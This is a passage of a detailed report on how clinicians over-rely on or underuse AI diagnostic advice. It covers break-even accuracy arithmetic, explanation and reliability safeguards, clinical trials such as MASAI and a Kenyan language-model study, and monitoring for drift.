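| Drug's true effectiveness, from 0 to 100 | 50 | 0 |
| Average rating for "highly sensitive" patients | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Average rating for "less sensitive" patients | 51.0 | 47.2 |

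In the first experiment, the physicians' treatment decisions made the false labels look true. They treated 89.3 per cent of the "highly sensitive" patients, so about 0.893 × 70 + 0.107 × 20 = 65 per cent of that group should have recovered. The figure for the "less sensitive" patients is about 48 per cent, because fewer of them got the drug. A physician who compared the groups' overall recovery rates would have seen the AI's prediction come true. To find the error, she had to compare only the treated patients. Confounding by treatment, which affected the model's training data, also affected the physicians' experience.

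In the second experiment, the drug did nothing, but physicians rated it as more than moderately effective in the "highly sensitive" patients. They had left only about six or seven of those 30 patients untreated, so they had little evidence of how well people recovered without it.

Vinas and colleagues concede that following the labels may have been reasonable. The physicians knew nothing else about the disease, and doctors normally have good grounds to follow an established classification. Nobody told them whether the AI had been validated. The experiment also had no group without the AI label, so the objection to the Pakistani trial applies here too. Members of the public showed the same pattern in an earlier version of the experiment, which did not present the classification as an AI's. This suggests, but does not prove, that an authoritative label can have this effect whatever its source.

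### When advice helps, or clinicians ignore it

Correct advice can greatly improve decisions. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (2025), Goh, Bunning and colleagues showed 50 US physicians a video of an actor playing a patient with possible heart trouble. The physicians answered four questions, received help from GPT-4, and could then change their answers. Accuracy rose from 47 to 65 per cent among those who saw a white man, and from 63 to 80 per cent among those who saw a Black woman.

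None of the physicians received deliberately wrong advice, so the study measures the benefit of listening to the AI but not the harm. It also used a single case. On the first question, only 12 per cent of the physicians initially chose the right answer, aspirin and an immediate referral to the emergency department. Most chose a stress test within two or three days. When the researchers asked ChatGPT the same question again in May 2024, it sometimes recommended the stress test. A physician using that version might have become more confident in the wrong answer.

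Other trials found that doctors underused good advice. In one that Sánchez reviews, physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76 per cent on diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74 per cent, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 92 per cent. That looks like under-reliance, though some physicians may have asked it less effective questions than the researchers did.

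Stronger evidence of benefit comes from real patients. In MASAI, a randomised trial of breast screening in Sweden that Sánchez also describes, AI-supported reading detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading by two radiologists.

These results mostly measure what happens when the advice is good, so they do not contradict those of Dratsch or Qazi. The studies do disagree on how readily clinicians follow advice of any kind, with the dermatologists far more resistant than the nurses. Choudhury and colleagues point out that the dermatologists were specialists judging images in their own field. They had also committed to an answer before seeing the AI's. A hospital therefore cannot estimate its own rate of over-reliance from a study of other staff doing another task.

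### When a tool does more harm than good

A model's errors and clinicians' over-reliance combine to determine whether a tool helps. Suppose clinicians judging sepsis cases alone are right 80 per cent of the time, whether the case is one the tool gets right or wrong. With the tool, they are right 95 per cent of the time when its advice is right and 45 per cent when it is wrong. If *p* is the share of cases in which the tool is right, then:

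accuracy with the tool = *p* × 95% + (1 − *p*) × 45%

Right advice adds 15 points and wrong advice costs 35. The tool breaks even when the gains and losses cancel out:

break-even *p* = loss ÷ (gain + loss) = 35 ÷ (15 + 35) = 70%

| Tool is right | Clinicians with the tool are right | Change from working alone |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | +10 points |
| 80% | 85% | +5 points |
| 70% | 80% | 0 |
| 60% | 75% | −5 points |

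Now suppose two hospitals use the same software and their clinicians have the same habits. The tool is right in 90 per cent of cases at the hospital that developed it, but in 60 per cent at the other, where patients are older and staff measure lactate later. For every 1,000 patients, clinicians using the tool make 100 more correct decisions at the first hospital and 50 fewer at the second.

This harm occurs only when clinicians over-rely on the tool and distribution shift lowers its accuracy. If clinicians could disregard all wrong advice, they would still be right 80 per cent of the time when the tool was wrong, so distribution shift could reduce the tool's benefit but not make it harmful. If the tool stayed 90 per cent accurate everywhere, clinicians who over-relied on it to the same degree would still gain more from right advice than they lost from wrong advice. Staff at the second hospital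 may eventually become more sceptical, but the experiments by Vinas and colleagues are a reason not to count on it.

Reducing over-reliance lowers the accuracy the tool needs to break even. If clinicians were right 65 per cent of the time after wrong advice, the loss would be 15 points and the tool would break even at 50 per cent accuracy. The second hospital would then gain 3 points instead of losing 5.

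The break-even point also depends on which cases the tool gets wrong. If its errors are mostly on hard cases, where clinicians alone would be right only 60 per cent of the time, a drop to 45 per cent is a loss of 15 points instead of 35. This is another reason to record unaided answers and compare them separately for cases with right and wrong advice.

The counts from Küper and colleagues allow the same calculation with real clinicians. Right advice raised the dermatologists' accuracy by 3.1 points and wrong advice lowered it by 7.1, so the AI would have to be right in 7.1 ÷ (3.1 + 7.1), or about 70 per cent, of cases to break even. That is almost the same as for the invented clinicians, although the dermatologists followed the AI far less. Their caution reduced both the gains and the losses, but a tool that was right in only 60 per cent of cases would still have made them slightly less accurate,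 assuming they treated its advice the same way.

These figures count every mistake equally. In sepsis, a missed case is usually worse than a needless course of antibiotics, so a hospital should do the calculation separately for patients with and without sepsis, then weight the two results by the harm each kind of mistake does.

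## Reduce over-reliance while keeping the benefit

A hospital could end over-reliance by switching a tool off, but it would lose the good advice along with the bad. A useful safeguard makes clinicians more selective, so that they reject more of the wrong advice and still accept most of the right advice. Its effect on their accuracy is:

net gain = (share of advice that is wrong × points gained when it is wrong) − (share that is right × points lost when it is right)

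Suppose a tool is right in 90 per cent of cases, and a warning raises clinicians' accuracy by 20 percentage points when its advice is wrong. That adds 0.1 × 20 = 2 points to overall accuracy. But if the warning also makes clinicians doubt correct advice, and their accuracy on those cases falls by more than about 2 ÷ 0.9 = 2.2 points, overall accuracy would be higher without the warning.

| Safeguard | How it should work | Likely cost |
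|---|---|---|
| Explanation | The clinician sees faulty reasoning and rejects the advice | Reading time, and more belief in wrong answers that come with good reasons |
| Reliability information | The clinician checks harder where the tool often fails | Right advice rejected after a false warning |
| Own judgement first | The clinician forms a view before the advice can influence it | Time on every case, and reluctance to drop a wrong first answer |
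| Advice on request | The clinician sees advice only when she wants help | No correction of mistakes she is unaware of |
| Second reader | A colleague decides when the clinician and the tool disagree | The colleague's time |
| AI literacy training | The clinician learns how and where such tools fail | Hours away from patients |

### Heat maps did not expose a biased model

In 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a model with an obvious fault. They asked 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to judge whether patients with acute respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Some AI predictions came from models the researchers had deliberately biased. One such model predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over, according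 to Malcom and Smith in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Half the clinicians also saw a heat map highlighting the parts of the chest X-ray that most influenced the prediction.

Without AI, the clinicians were right 73 per cent of the time. The table shows the change from that figure in percentage points.

| Model | Prediction only | Prediction with heat map |
|---|---|---|
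| Ordinary | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heat maps recovered only about 2 of the 11 points that clinicians lost to the biased models, a difference that was not statistically significant. Jabbour told The Hospitalist, a medical news outlet, that her team had chosen heat maps that plainly highlighted features unrelated to the illness, such as low bone density in patients over 80. The team expected clinicians to notice and stop relying on the model.

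To catch the fault, a clinician had to know that the colours marked what the model had used, then work out that bone density is no reason to diagnose pneumonia. A radiologist might have done better. The researchers list the choice of participants and the web-based format as limitations.

### Why an explanation can persuade without exposing errors

An explanation helps a clinician to detect errors only if explanations of wrong answers look worse than explanations of right ones. In terms of odds:

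odds that advice is right after a convincing explanation = odds before × (share of right answers explained convincingly ÷ share of wrong answers explained convincingly)

Suppose a tool is right 80 per cent of the time, and 90 per cent of its right answers and 30 per cent of its wrong ones come with convincing explanations. Out of 100 answers, 72 right ones and 6 wrong ones would have convincing explanations, so a convincing explanation raises the chance that an answer is right to 92 per cent. An unconvincing one lowers it to 36 per cent, which is a useful warning. But if 80 per cent of the wrong answers also come with convincing explanations, a convincing explanation raises the chance only to 82 per cent, which gives a clinician little reason to feel surer.

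Language models are good at writing plausible reasons for wrong answers. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) had an image model classify photographs of skin and a language model, GPT-4V, explain the result. When the image model mistook a harmless mole for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, GPT-4V described the mole's shape, colour and border as signs of melanoma. It rarely invented features but often cited ones that were faint or only partly present. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026, but the figures here come from the December 2025 preprint.

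In the first of two experiments, 623 members of the public judged whether each of 12 photographs showed melanoma or a harmless mole. The AI was right about ten of them. Each person saw one of four displays. The first three columns of figures are in percentage points, and the break-even accuracy is again loss ÷ (gain + loss).

| Display | Overall change | Change when the AI was right | Change when it was wrong | Break-even accuracy |
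|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence | +4.8 | +8.6 | −14.6 | 63% |
| With a heat map | +5.5 | +9.5 | −15.3 | 62% |
| With similar images | +6.3 | +10.9 | −17.0 | 61% |
| With text from GPT-4V | +7.7 | +13.4 | −21.1 | 61% |

Text led people to follow the AI more often whether it was right or wrong. The break-even accuracy hardly changed, so the text made them no better at telling good advice from bad. They gained overall because the AI was right five times out of six. If it had been right only half the time, they would have lost about 3.9 points with the text, compared with 3.0 with the prediction alone.

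Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that non-experts found vague or generic explanations more convincing. A statement such as "the border is irregular" fits many moles, so a reader who looks for an irregular border will often find one. Xu, Hu and colleagues also suggest that people accept a complete narrative with less effort than a heat map or a set of similar images, which they have to interpret. Sánchez considers it plausible but untested that fluent wording increases automation bias. The skin experiment comes close to testing this in lay people, although its text added content as well as fluency.

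### Were the physicians really resistant?

In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians named up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 skin photographs. The AI was right about 79 per cent of them. Wrong advice hardly changed the physicians' accuracy with any of the four displays, and Xu, Hu and colleagues conclude that medical expertise protected them.

That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. Without AI, the physicians' first diagnosis was right only 11.5 per cent of the time, so wrong advice could not lower their accuracy much. A physician who replaced her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis would have counted as unaffected. The physicians made roughly 380 judgements with wrong advice. If they would have been right in 11.5 per cent of those cases without AI, only about 44 judgements could have revealed over-reliance.

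Medical students relied on the AI more than physicians did on the same task, which is better evidence that expertise affects reliance. But this does not show that physicians can safely ignore the risk, especially as the radiologists and nurses in other experiments often followed wrong advice.

The physicians' accuracy also rose least with text explanations, by 17.7 points compared with 25.8 for the prediction alone, although Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) notes that the difference was not statistically significant. But the physicians had a better sense of when they were right with text than without AI. The correlation between their confidence and their accuracy was 0.49 with text and 0.08 without AI.

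### Explanations that helped

Other studies have found that explanations improve accuracy. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each. Every case had a short description and at least one CT or MRI scan. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning from GPT-4 were 12.2 points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation. A list of five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification, did not significantly improve accuracy.

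Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helps physicians find and correct the model's errors. But asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also changed its answers. It got 16 of the 20 cases right with reasoning and 15 without, and that one extra case could account for up to 5 points of the 7.2-point advantage over the unexplained diagnosis. After the researchers adjusted for differences between the radiologists, that advantage was no longer significant at the usual 5 per cent level.

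In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists scored 79.9 per cent with AI predictions alone and 82.7 per cent with explanations added. With the explanations, 34 of them improved, 20 got worse and 22 did not change. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes 35 neurosurgeons whose accuracy on brain scans rose from 82.5 to 87.7 per cent with AI. Adding heat maps raised it to 88.5 per cent, which was not a significant further gain.

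The wider literature is just as divided. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* found 53 studies on explanations or displays of uncertainty. In 38 of them, researchers reported benefits for interpretability and accuracy, while 22 showed that the format mattered, with some formats adding mental effort or encouraging over-reliance. A hospital can reasonably use explanations to help clinicians find a lesion or understand a suggestion, but it should not count them as protection against wrong advice unless it has tested them with wrong advice.

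### Tell clinicians where the tool fails

A clinician who knows that a tool is 90 per cent accurate still can't tell whether this patient is in the other 10 per cent. Case-specific reliability information narrows the question to patients like hers. For an invented sepsis tool, it could work like this:

1. The software finds past patients with known outcomes who resemble the new one, for example in age, vital signs and heart drugs.
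2. It counts how often the tool was right about them.
3. It shows the count next to the advice, such as "right in 24 of 40 similar patients".

This count differs from the model's own confidence, which can be high when the model is wrong. But with 24 right out of 40, the tool's true accuracy in such patients could plausibly be from about 45 to 74 per cent, and with 6 right out of 10, from about 31 to 83 per cent. The hospital also needs reliable outcomes for past patients, and the tool should abstain when a new patient is unlike any of them.

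*Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) draws on an experiment with 272 participants that compared five ways of describing an AI's performance. Showing how the AI had performed on similar past cases improved decisions, especially when the AI was confident but wrong, while stating its overall accuracy did not. The abstract does not identify the participants as clinicians, so the result is a reason to test the method in hospitals but does not prove that it works there.

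In a 2026 trial, Qazi and colleagues tested a behavioural nudge on physicians. A nudge is a small change in how a choice is presented that leaves people free to choose. The 72 physicians, who had all completed AI training, worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. Half the physicians saw only the recommendations. The others also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard benchmark and, for each recommendation, a score with a traffic-light colour. The score was the average of ratings by three language models from different families.

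The nudged physicians scored 7.6 points higher for diagnostic reasoning, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9. The trial tested both parts of the nudge together, so it cannot show which one helped. The experiment with 272 people suggests the traffic light helped, because overall accuracy made no difference there.

An average across all six cases also doesn't show whether the nudge made physicians do worse when the recommendation was sound. They might have gained 15 points on the flawed recommendations and lost nothing on the sound ones, or gained 20 on the flawed ones and lost 5 on the sound ones. Both patterns give about the same average because half the recommendations were flawed. With a tool that is right 90 per cent of the time, the first pattern would raise the average by 1.5 points and the second would lower it by 2.5 (0.1 × 20 − 0.9 × 5). Before adopting the nudge, a hospital needs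 to see the two results separately and know how long the extra checking takes.

The traffic light may work less well on a language model's natural mistakes. In the trial, researchers inserted errors into the recommendations, and other models may easily spot those. If all the models have learned the same misconception, they will rate the resulting mistake highly, and a green light will make it more persuasive.

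### Record a judgement before seeing the advice

People who see advice first tend to start from it and adjust too little, which psychologists call anchoring. Clinicians who write down a diagnosis first have something to compare with the advice. Xu, Hu and colleagues varied the order in their skin experiments and counted how many people were never right when the AI was wrong. Among physicians who saw text explanations, showing the AI's answer first raised that share by 19 percentage points. But the study split 153 physicians among eight groups, so 19 points is about four people. Final accuracy did not differ between the two orders.

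*From tool to teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested the order in which the physician and the AI assess a case, with 70 US physicians and a customised version of GPT-4. After both had assessed a written case, the software listed where they agreed and disagreed and criticised each diagnosis.

| | AI first | Physician first |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 85% | 82% |
| Average time per case | 631 seconds | 688 seconds |

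Physicians using only conventional resources scored 75 per cent. The differences in the table were not statistically significant, though the physician-first group took 92 seconds longer than the AI-first group after the researchers excluded six people who had not followed the instructions. The AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to the patient, and that difference was statistically significant.

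The researchers did not deliberately include wrong advice, so the trial measured the downside of answering before seeing the AI's advice but not whether doing so protects clinicians from wrong advice. Clinicians who answer first may also reject good advice. Küper and colleagues tested dermatologists who all answered first, and they rarely corrected their mistakes when the advice was right.

Everett and colleagues also found that the physician's diagnoses could anchor the AI's. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48 per cent of the time when the physician went first, compared with 3 per cent when the AI went first. A doctor who enters "probably pneumonia" and receives "pneumonia" may mistake a repetition of her own view for a second opinion. The software should therefore finish its own assessment before it receives hers.

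Clinicians should also record why they change an answer. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* reports that radiology residents sometimes changed a mammogram rating because the AI had pointed to something they had missed. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was that they trusted the AI more than their own judgement. A resident who becomes more confident without seeing anything new in the image has not checked the advice.

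### Show advice on request, or call a second reader

Clinicians could get AI advice where it is most useful by asking for it only when they are unsure. *Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses*, a 2023 study of chest X-rays for a severe lung condition, indirectly supports this idea. When physicians were not confident, the AI was often more accurate than they were. But clinicians who are unsure will also have difficulty noticing when the AI is wrong, and this approach doesn't help those who are confident but mistaken, because they won't ask for advice.

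In both trials by Qazi and colleagues, physicians could choose whether to consult ChatGPT. In the earlier trial, those offered flawed recommendations still did worse, so choice alone is not enough protection. The trials do not show whether choice reduces over-reliance, because neither included a group that saw the advice automatically.

A hospital can use clinicians' unaided answers to estimate how much extra work it would take to send disagreements with the AI to a second clinician. In the skin-lesion experiment by Küper and colleagues, either the dermatologist's first answer or the AI's was correct, but not both, in 1,953 of 5,352 judgements, so a second clinician would have had to review about 36 per cent of them. Those reviews would have covered 1,384 of the dermatologists' 1,930 initial mistakes, or 72 per cent. In the other 546, the AI was wrong too, so no disagreement would have revealed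 the mistake. These counts don't measure how many of the referred mistakes the second clinician would correct.

Xu, Hu and colleagues recommend a second human opinion when AI advice substantially changes a clinician's initial assessment, but they did not test this rule. It works only if the clinician gives her assessment before seeing the advice. If she sees the advice first and follows it, there is no visible disagreement, so nobody calls the second reader.

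Studies of related arrangements provide closer evidence. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* cites a study in which AI support for detecting bleeding in the skull worked best as a second reader alongside radiologists. In the chest X-ray study, having the AI read the images first and pass the uncertain ones to physicians worked better than using either the AI or physicians alone. This saves time, but nobody checks the images the AI is confident about, even when it is wrong.

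### Train clinicians to use AI

Neither Qazi trial tested the effect of AI literacy training, because every physician in both had completed some. The nudge trial required at least 10 hours, including hands-on practice, according to its registry entry. Physicians in the earlier trial still over-relied on AI despite their training, though the training may have reduced the problem. Measuring its effect would require a trial that randomly assigns clinicians to training and then gives everyone a mix of right and wrong AI advice.

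It is also unclear what to teach. In the experiment with 272 people, participants made better decisions but did not report understanding the system better. Gurney and colleagues take this as a sign that people learn more from exposure than from explanation. Practice cases that include the tool's real errors may therefore be more useful than a lecture on neural networks. Feedback alone is unlikely to be enough, since participants in the study by Choudhury and colleagues often accepted wrong advice despite receiving feedback.

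### Choose safeguards for the situation

An emergency alarm leaves little time to weigh advice. A nurse who hears an alarm for low blood pressure can check it independently by looking at the patient and repeating the reading, but she cannot study an explanation or wait for a second reader. The screen should show the measurement that set off the alarm, and the nurse should examine the patient before starting a drug. She is much less likely to catch an emergency that the AI misses, because she has no reason to look when no alarm sounds. The hospital should therefore keep its ordinary monitor alarms and routine checks. None of the trials above tested an emergency alarm, so this advice rests on reasoning about the task.

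Image reading usually allows more time, and the image is independent evidence. A radiologist can record her own reading before seeing the AI's, then send important disagreements to a colleague. If recording the first reading adds 20 seconds to each of 90 scans a day, it takes half an hour. A hospital that cannot spare the time could use the procedure only for less experienced readers and for types of image on which the tool often fails. Heat maps can direct her to a finding, but she should judge the finding from the image.

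A clinician who asks a language model for open-ended advice often has several minutes to judge the answer but may lack the knowledge to do so, which may be why she asked. The model's reasons are not independent evidence, because they come from the same source as its answer. Before asking, she should write down her own working diagnosis, and she should leave it out of the question. She should then check any claim that would change treatment against the patient's results, a guideline or a drug reference, even if other models find no problem with it. If they do find one, that is a good reason to check further. If she can't verify the claim herself, she should ask a colleague who can before acting on it.

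## Run trials, then monitor the tool in use

Tests on old records, altered patient data and invented cases cannot show whether patients do better once a hospital uses a tool, and few developers go on to study this. TechTarget's *Less than 1% of FDA-cleared AI devices tested for clinical benefits* reports on a study of the 1,357 AI devices the FDA had cleared by 5 December 2025. The researchers could link only 34 of them to a registered prospective trial, and only three to an evaluation of outcomes such as deaths or readmissions.

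The last stages of testing expose patients to the tool gradually, through a silent trial, then a small supervised release, then a comparative trial and then continued monitoring. *Artificial Intelligence for Automated Recognition of Hepatocystic Anatomy During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, a review of software that labels anatomy during gallbladder surgery, recommends the same order. Before each stage, the hospital should write down which results would make it stop.

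### Silent trial

In a silent trial, the model runs on data from current patients, but the staff who treat them cannot see its output. Researchers usually clean old records before using them, but in a live feed a lactate result may arrive late, in the wrong unit or not at all. The trial also shows how many alarms staff would receive, which matters because a ward may cope with 80 a month but not with 40 a day.

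For example, a hypothetical hospital with 20 cases of septic shock a month is testing an alarm for the condition. Measuring a sensitivity of about 80 per cent to within 10 points either way takes about 60 cases, so the silent trial should last three months. The hospital should stop after the silent trial if the model falls short of the accuracy set in its context of use, or if the data feed keeps failing.

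A silent trial is the last stage at which the model cannot change the outcomes that testers use to judge it, because nobody acts on its output. But a silent trial doesn't show how staff will respond to that output.

### Small supervised release

Next, the hospital shows the output to a few trained users on one or two wards, with someone from the project team close by. Staff now run into problems that no dataset contains. Nurses may silence an alarm that always sounds during the shift handover, or a doctor may miss a warning because another window covers it. The team should record how long staff take to reach the patient, how many alarms nobody answers, and why staff override the advice.

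*Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* recommends gradual release with a rollback plan, which explains how staff will return to their old way of working. The hospital should pause if the tool may have contributed to serious harm, or if staff leave many alarms unanswered. A few weeks of use on two wards will include too few deaths to show whether the tool saves lives.

### Randomised and stepped trials

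A before-and-after comparison like COMPOSER's can make improvements with other causes look like effects of the tool. A randomised trial assigns the tool by chance, so other changes affect both groups.

Trials can also provide evidence about a model whose workings nobody fully understands. *What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?* (Ratti and Zuchowski, 2026) builds on London's 2019 argument that medicine already relies on trials in this way for drugs. Doctors prescribe some drugs without knowing exactly how they work, because trials have shown that they are effective. The comparison is limited because a tablet is chemically the same in every hospital, while a model's output depends on local data and can change with an update.

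Researchers can randomise individual patients, but a doctor who sees the tool's advice about one patient may treat the next one differently too. Randomising doctors or wards reduces this problem at a cost in precision, because patients of the same doctor tend to have similar results:

effective number of patients = number of patients ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

Here *m* is the number of patients per doctor and *r* is how similar one doctor's patients are to each other, on a scale from 0 to 1. If 100 doctors see 90 patients each and *r* is 0.01, the 9,000 patients provide as much information as about 4,760 independent ones.

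In a stepped-wedge trial, every ward eventually gets the tool, and chance decides the order.

| Ward | Months 1–3 | Months 4–6 | Months 7–9 | Months 10–12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | No tool | Tool | Tool | Tool |
| Second | No tool | No tool | Tool | Tool |
| Third | No tool | No tool | No tool | Tool |

This design suits a hospital with too few trainers to start everywhere at once. Its weakness is that most use of the tool falls late in the year, so researchers have to separate the tool's effect from that of a winter flu wave.

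An independent committee should examine the results during the trial and stop the trial if patients do clearly worse with the tool. Each check needs a stricter standard of proof than usual because repeated testing raises the chance of a false result. If the tool has no effect and the committee tests it five times at the ordinary 5 per cent level, the chance of at least one false result is about 14 per cent.

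### Breast screening in Sweden

MASAI, a Swedish breast screening trial, is a good example of AI support that worked. Researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or to standard reading by two radiologists. According to Lund University, the AI gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists would read it, and marked suspicious areas for them. In interim results, AI support cut reading work by 44 per cent, according to Telegraph India's *AI-supported mammography more effective than standard screening*.

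Finding more cancers does not prove that screening has improved, because some of them might never have made the women ill. The main outcome was therefore interval cancers, meaning cancers diagnosed between a clear screen and the next one, or within two years of a woman's last screen. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported these results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The counts in the table come from Telegraph India.

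| | AI-supported reading | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The researchers designed the trial to rule out a 20 per cent rise in interval cancers. The ratio between the groups was 0.88, with a plausible range of 0.65 to 1.18, so the trial narrowly met its goal. Because the range includes an 18 per cent increase, the trial did not establish that interval cancers fell, although Telegraph India describes the result as a 12 per cent reduction. The trial did show that radiologists could do far less reading without a large rise in missed cancers.

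The gain in sensitivity also needs careful interpretation. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers, so it had 65 more cancers in total, although the groups were almost the same size. Chance may explain part of this excess. Standard screening would probably have found some of these cancers in a later round, and others might never have caused illness. All of them count as successes when sensitivity is calculated. Without those 65, the AI group's sensitivity would be 273 ÷ 355, or 77 per cent. If the AI only found cancers sooner, women in that group should have fewer at their next screen.

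A larger trial in England may settle whether AI-aided screening reduces interval cancers. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that the trial will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years. If the women were split into two equal groups and interval cancers occurred at Sweden's rates, a ratio of 0.88 would have a range of about 0.78 to 0.99, which excludes 1, the value for no effect.

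### A language model in Kenyan clinics

AI Consult, a tool built on a language model, reads what a clinician types into the patient's record and comments on the diagnosis and treatment. Penda Health, a private network of clinics in and around Nairobi, first studied it with OpenAI. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) compared 39,849 visits with and without the tool and found fewer diagnostic and treatment errors in the visits with it. Correcting an error does not always change what happens to the patient, so a randomised trial followed.

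Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues report that trial in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. From April to July 2025, they randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the tool. Clinical officers complete a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care. The tool used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since overtaken. Treatment failed within 14 days for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2 per cent) whose clinical officers had the tool, and for 94 of 4,654 (2.0 per cent) whose officers did not.

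After adjustment for clinic and clinical officer, the odds of failure were 23 per cent lower with the tool (plausible range 45 per cent lower to 8 per cent higher). The raw and adjusted results may point in opposite directions because the two groups were distributed differently across clinics. At one clinic, 1,088 patients saw officers with the tool and 401 saw officers without it. At another, 90 saw officers with the tool and 585 saw officers without it. If patients at the first clinic were sicker, the raw failure rate with the tool would look worse even if the tool helped at both clinics. Neither result shows a statistically significant benefit.

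Experts rated the recorded diagnoses and treatment plans as appropriate more often with the tool. The headline of a University of Birmingham press release, *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, is based on this kind of result rather than the main outcome. Antibiotic prescribing for fever and the diagnosis of high blood pressure did not differ significantly between the groups.

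The officers often failed to use good advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the tool's most serious warnings and judged 918 of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 42 at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The experts considered the officer's response unjustified in 716 cases.

The trial's estimates range from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more, so a large benefit is unlikely but a small one is still possible. Failures were rarer than Agweyu and colleagues had expected, and 14 days may have been too short for some benefits to appear. Penda also audits its clinicians regularly, which probably left less room for improvement than at many other clinics.

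### Why success in one task does not carry over

In MASAI, the AI answered one question about one kind of image, and radiologists responded in a standard way. AI Consult had to comment on fevers, rashes, injuries and high blood pressure, using only what the officer had typed. If an officer didn't ask about weight loss, the model could not take it into account.

In general care, there are also more steps between a tool's advice and the patient's outcome. Suppose treatment fails in 20 of every 1,000 patients, and wrong decisions cause 10 of those failures. If a tool flags six of those 10 decisions and clinicians act on half of its warnings, it prevents three failures per 1,000 patients. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference, a trial would need about 32,000 patients in each group, even before allowing for the fact that some clinicians treat many of them. The Kenyan trial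 had about 4,700 in each group.

MASAI's success may not extend to breast screening everywhere. Part of the saving came from dropping the second reader, which is impossible in countries where only one radiologist reads each mammogram. Kalyan Sivasailam, who runs an Indian radiology AI company, told the news agency PTI that India has no national screening programme and that image quality varies greatly between hospitals. He expects an AI system would need validation on the mix of equipment used there.

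### Drift in patients, equipment and care

A tool can become less accurate after a successful trial even if nobody touches the software. Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025), in *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*, separate changes in the inputs, in how common the condition is, and in how the inputs relate to the outcome. For the septic shock alarm, these might look as follows, with a change of equipment added:

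| What changes | Example |
|---|---|
| Patients | The hospital opens a cancer unit, so more patients have weak immune systems |
| How common the condition is | A flu wave doubles the number of shock cases |
| How inputs relate to the outcome | Doctors prescribe more drugs that slow the heart, so fewer patients in early shock have a fast pulse |
| Equipment | The laboratory starts reporting lactate in a different unit |

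The last change can do damage within hours. A normal lactate of 1 millimole per litre is about 9 milligrams per decilitre. If the laboratory switches units and nobody updates the software, healthy patients will seem to be in severe shock.

Other changes are slow and easy to miss. Guan and colleagues describe a study of seven kidney-injury models over nine years, in which discrimination stayed stable while calibration got worse. A hospital that tracked only AUROC would have missed the worsening calibration. Another study used 1.83 million patient records from Maryland and found that models predicting deaths in hospital remained effective for more than a year, then slowly declined.

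Language models have an extra source of drift, because a supplier can change the model behind the same product name. When researchers asked GPT-4 the same radiology exam questions again after several months, it chose a different answer 25.5 per cent of the time. Some of this may have been ordinary randomness, which researchers can measure by asking each question several times on the same day.

### When a useful alarm looks wrong

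A good alarm prompts staff to treat a patient, and the treatment may prevent the event the alarm predicted, so the alarm is recorded as false. If the septic shock alarm flags 80 patients a month, and early antibiotics and fluids prevent half of the cases it catches, those prevented cases would be recorded as false alarms.

| Per month | Silent trial | In use |
|---|---|---|
| Patients flagged | 80 | 80 |
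| Flagged patients who develop shock | 16 | 8 |
| Other patients who develop shock | 4 | 4 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 67% |
| Positive predictive value | 20% | 10% |

Both measures have fallen, even though the model has not changed and eight patients a month avoid shock because of it. Guan and colleagues describe a common monitoring rule that reports a fault when performance drops more than a set margin below its earlier level. With a margin of 10 points for sensitivity, that rule would report a fault in this alarm, although sensitivity fell because the alarm is preventing shock.

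Retraining the model on the new records would make the problem worse. As in the asthma example, confounding by treatment could lead the new model to underestimate the danger of alarming vital signs, this time because the tool itself prompted the treatment.

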